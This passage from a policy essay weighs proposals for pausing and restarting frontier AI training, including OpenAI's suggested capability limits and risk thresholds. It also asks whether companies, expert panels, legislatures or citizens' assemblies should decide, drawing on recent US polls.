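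The AI Futures Project responded a week later with *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which sets out options for the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Lifland and colleagues call this a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. Passing those rules would end the pause, regardless of what anyone had learned about the models by then.

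Two of their other options would slow training without stopping it. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. The other would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Both rules would give auditors something definite to check, but would restrict a safe model as tightly as a dangerous one.

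Lifland and colleagues think the ideal system would limit the risk directly. The government would set a maximum and delegate to independent experts the job of judging whether each company stayed below it. Their example of a limit is "less than 1% existential risk per month", meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. At just under that limit, the risk over a year would be about 1 − 0.99¹² = 11%, which is higher than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. If three companies each ran that risk, the total would be about 30%. The figure is only an illustration, but a legislature that adopted it because 1% sounds small would be accepting a much larger risk over a year.

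The period that the risk estimate covers also matters in the hypothetical restart. If the 1% risk covered a four-month run, it would average about 0.25% a month, well within the limit. If it covered only the first month, the run would narrowly fail to meet the limit.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed another scheme on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It has two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grows and as people become more capable (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman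 Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

To measure capability, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This score could show when a model reaches a threshold, but not whether the safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. They did suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which testers can at least study. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal does not limit anything until the companies agree on a threshold, but his description is too harsh if they go on to agree on one.

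Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's leaders took a similar position in 2023, when they wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems. They admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and the new essay, more than three years later, does not provide one.

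### Companies, experts and governments

Karpf objects to letting companies set the pace at all. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but expects Anthropic to revise its commitments when they get in its way. He also doubts that outside evaluators would help much if companies let them in voluntarily. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

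Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the industry pays evaluators that much, they depend on it, but if they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate. He cites Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001, and in 2000 it earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it.

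But governments may not know enough to do better. Officials would have to rely on a company's own engineers to explain how its training works. Lifland and colleagues warn that their preferred system depends on subjective assessments of risk, which makes it more vulnerable than simpler rules to an incompetent or malicious government. Karpf's point about pay also applies to civil servants, who earn far less than AI engineers. Even legal powers do not guarantee independence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of large banks, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks.

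This reply is a good reason for governments to hire specialists and give them legal access to training runs. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision with companies, because the knowledge that helps them estimate the risk does not entitle them to accept it for everyone else.

The case for letting an independent expert body decide is strongest when several companies want to resume at different times. A standing panel could apply the same standard to each, whereas ministers might favor a national champion or the company with the best lobbyists. Panel members with fixed terms would also find it easier to refuse during an election campaign or a trade dispute. In the United States, political control might mean a faster restart than most voters want. President Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down for fear that China will gain an advantage, but most Americans think it is developing too fast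 (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

The case for political control is strongest on the standard of proof, the acceptable risk and the value of waiting, because experts' values may differ from the public's. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, offers some evidence that they do. It found that people who worked in AI were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. The sample must have included few such people, and an even larger share of them supported slow, heavily regulated development, which means that many must have supported both. Still, a panel drawn from the industry might accept a 1% risk more readily than the public would.

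Voters can also remove a government that decides badly, but someone first has to settle which government decides. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei wants any federal AI law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If that freedom covered restarts, a state could block a run that a federal agency had approved.

When a company has stopped a single run because of a known fault, delegation to experts seems the best of the four arrangements, provided that elected representatives have set the limits and can revise them. Delegation is quick, and such decisions would be frequent. Ending a general halt is a rarer and larger decision, and there is more time to make it, so a political vote is easier to justify. For a general halt, joint approval would be worth the delay to anyone who thinks a catastrophe is hundreds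 of times worse than a needless wait.

### Finding out whether the public agrees

Countries usually agree to things through their legislatures. Voters can replace a legislature's members, who can question witnesses, set conditions and pass laws that bind companies. Under the draft treaty, legislatures would have more influence over starting the halt than over ending it. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, but the draft makes amendments effective as soon as the Council agrees. A legislature could keep a say in the restart by reserving a vote for itself in the law that puts the treaty into effect.

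Polls are quicker, and several recent ones have asked Americans about AI:

- In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported on in October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
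- A September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.
- In Bryson Gillette's survey from autumn 2025, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. On superhuman AI, 64% were "not bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* explains that 30% thought it should never be developed and 34% only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.

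These polls show broad concern and strong support for regulation, but none of these questions was about whether to resume halted training or how much risk to accept. Someone who thinks AI is moving "too fast" may want stricter rules, a slower pace or a complete stop.

Bryson Gillette's survey comes closest to measuring public buy-in, and campaigners on both sides could cite it. Only 16% of respondents were "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions, and the pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous. If scientists confirmed that it was safe, the 34% who had set that condition might support it too, raising support to between 50% and 66%. The Statement does not say whether either figure would count as "strong".

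The wording may also have affected the answers. Before the questions on superhuman AI, respondents read a description of what it could do and were told that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description was not one-sided, since it mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but most people had probably not thought much about the subject before. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the survey, also organised the Statement, and it sometimes stretched the results. Hardin quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to come from the finding in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include people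 who were content with normal commercial development or were not sure.

The same survey asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, and the companies fourth. Much of the public would like scientists to have a large role in the decision, so public control and expert control conflict less than they seem to. If a legislature gave scientists that role, their authority would come from the public as well as from their expertise.

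A citizens' assembly gives people more time to form an opinion than a poll does. Organisers choose members by lottery, experts and campaigners present evidence, and the members discuss it before they vote. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion law in 2016 and 2017 and recommended making it much more liberal. Voters supported the change by about two to one in a 2018 referendum, so the assembly seems to have been a fair guide to the country's views. An assembly on AI could consider a question that doesn't suit a poll, such as whether a 1% risk is worth taking for earlier medical treatments. An assembly for the whole world is harder to arrange. A hundred people chosen by lottery from many countries produced a declaration for the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had promised to act on it.

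Public discussion may also improve the technical work, since even an accurate assessment can be useless if it answers a question that nobody affected was asking. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the National Research Council, which had published the Red Book in 1983, recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation instead of having experts finish their analysis before explaining it to everyone else. In analysis, specialists use systematic methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, officials, specialists and affected people discuss what the answers mean and what to study next.

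In 1992 and 1993, water companies, health officials and environmental groups in the US negotiated limits on the by-products of chlorine in drinking water. Chlorine kills dangerous microbes, but its by-products may cause cancer. The negotiators realised that strict limits might lead to more infections, and that nobody had enough data to compare the two dangers. They agreed on moderate limits to begin with, and on a programme to collect the missing data before anyone set stricter ones.

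In the imaginary restart, the governments might first ask where the 1% comes from. Suppose the panel answers that more than half of it is the risk that thieves will copy the finished model. The governments that want to wait might then ask how much better security would help, and the panel might estimate that three months of work would reduce the total risk to 0.5%. Some governments that could not accept 1% might accept 0.5%, and those that wanted to resume at once might prefer waiting three months to waiting another year. Alternating in this way could give the governments a better option than either of the two they began with, though it would not remove every disagreement about values.

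Nobody could recruit a citizens' assembly during a halt as short as OpenAI's in September 2026. For short halts, the public would have to discuss acceptable risk before anything went wrong, so that whoever decided on the restart already had a limit to apply.
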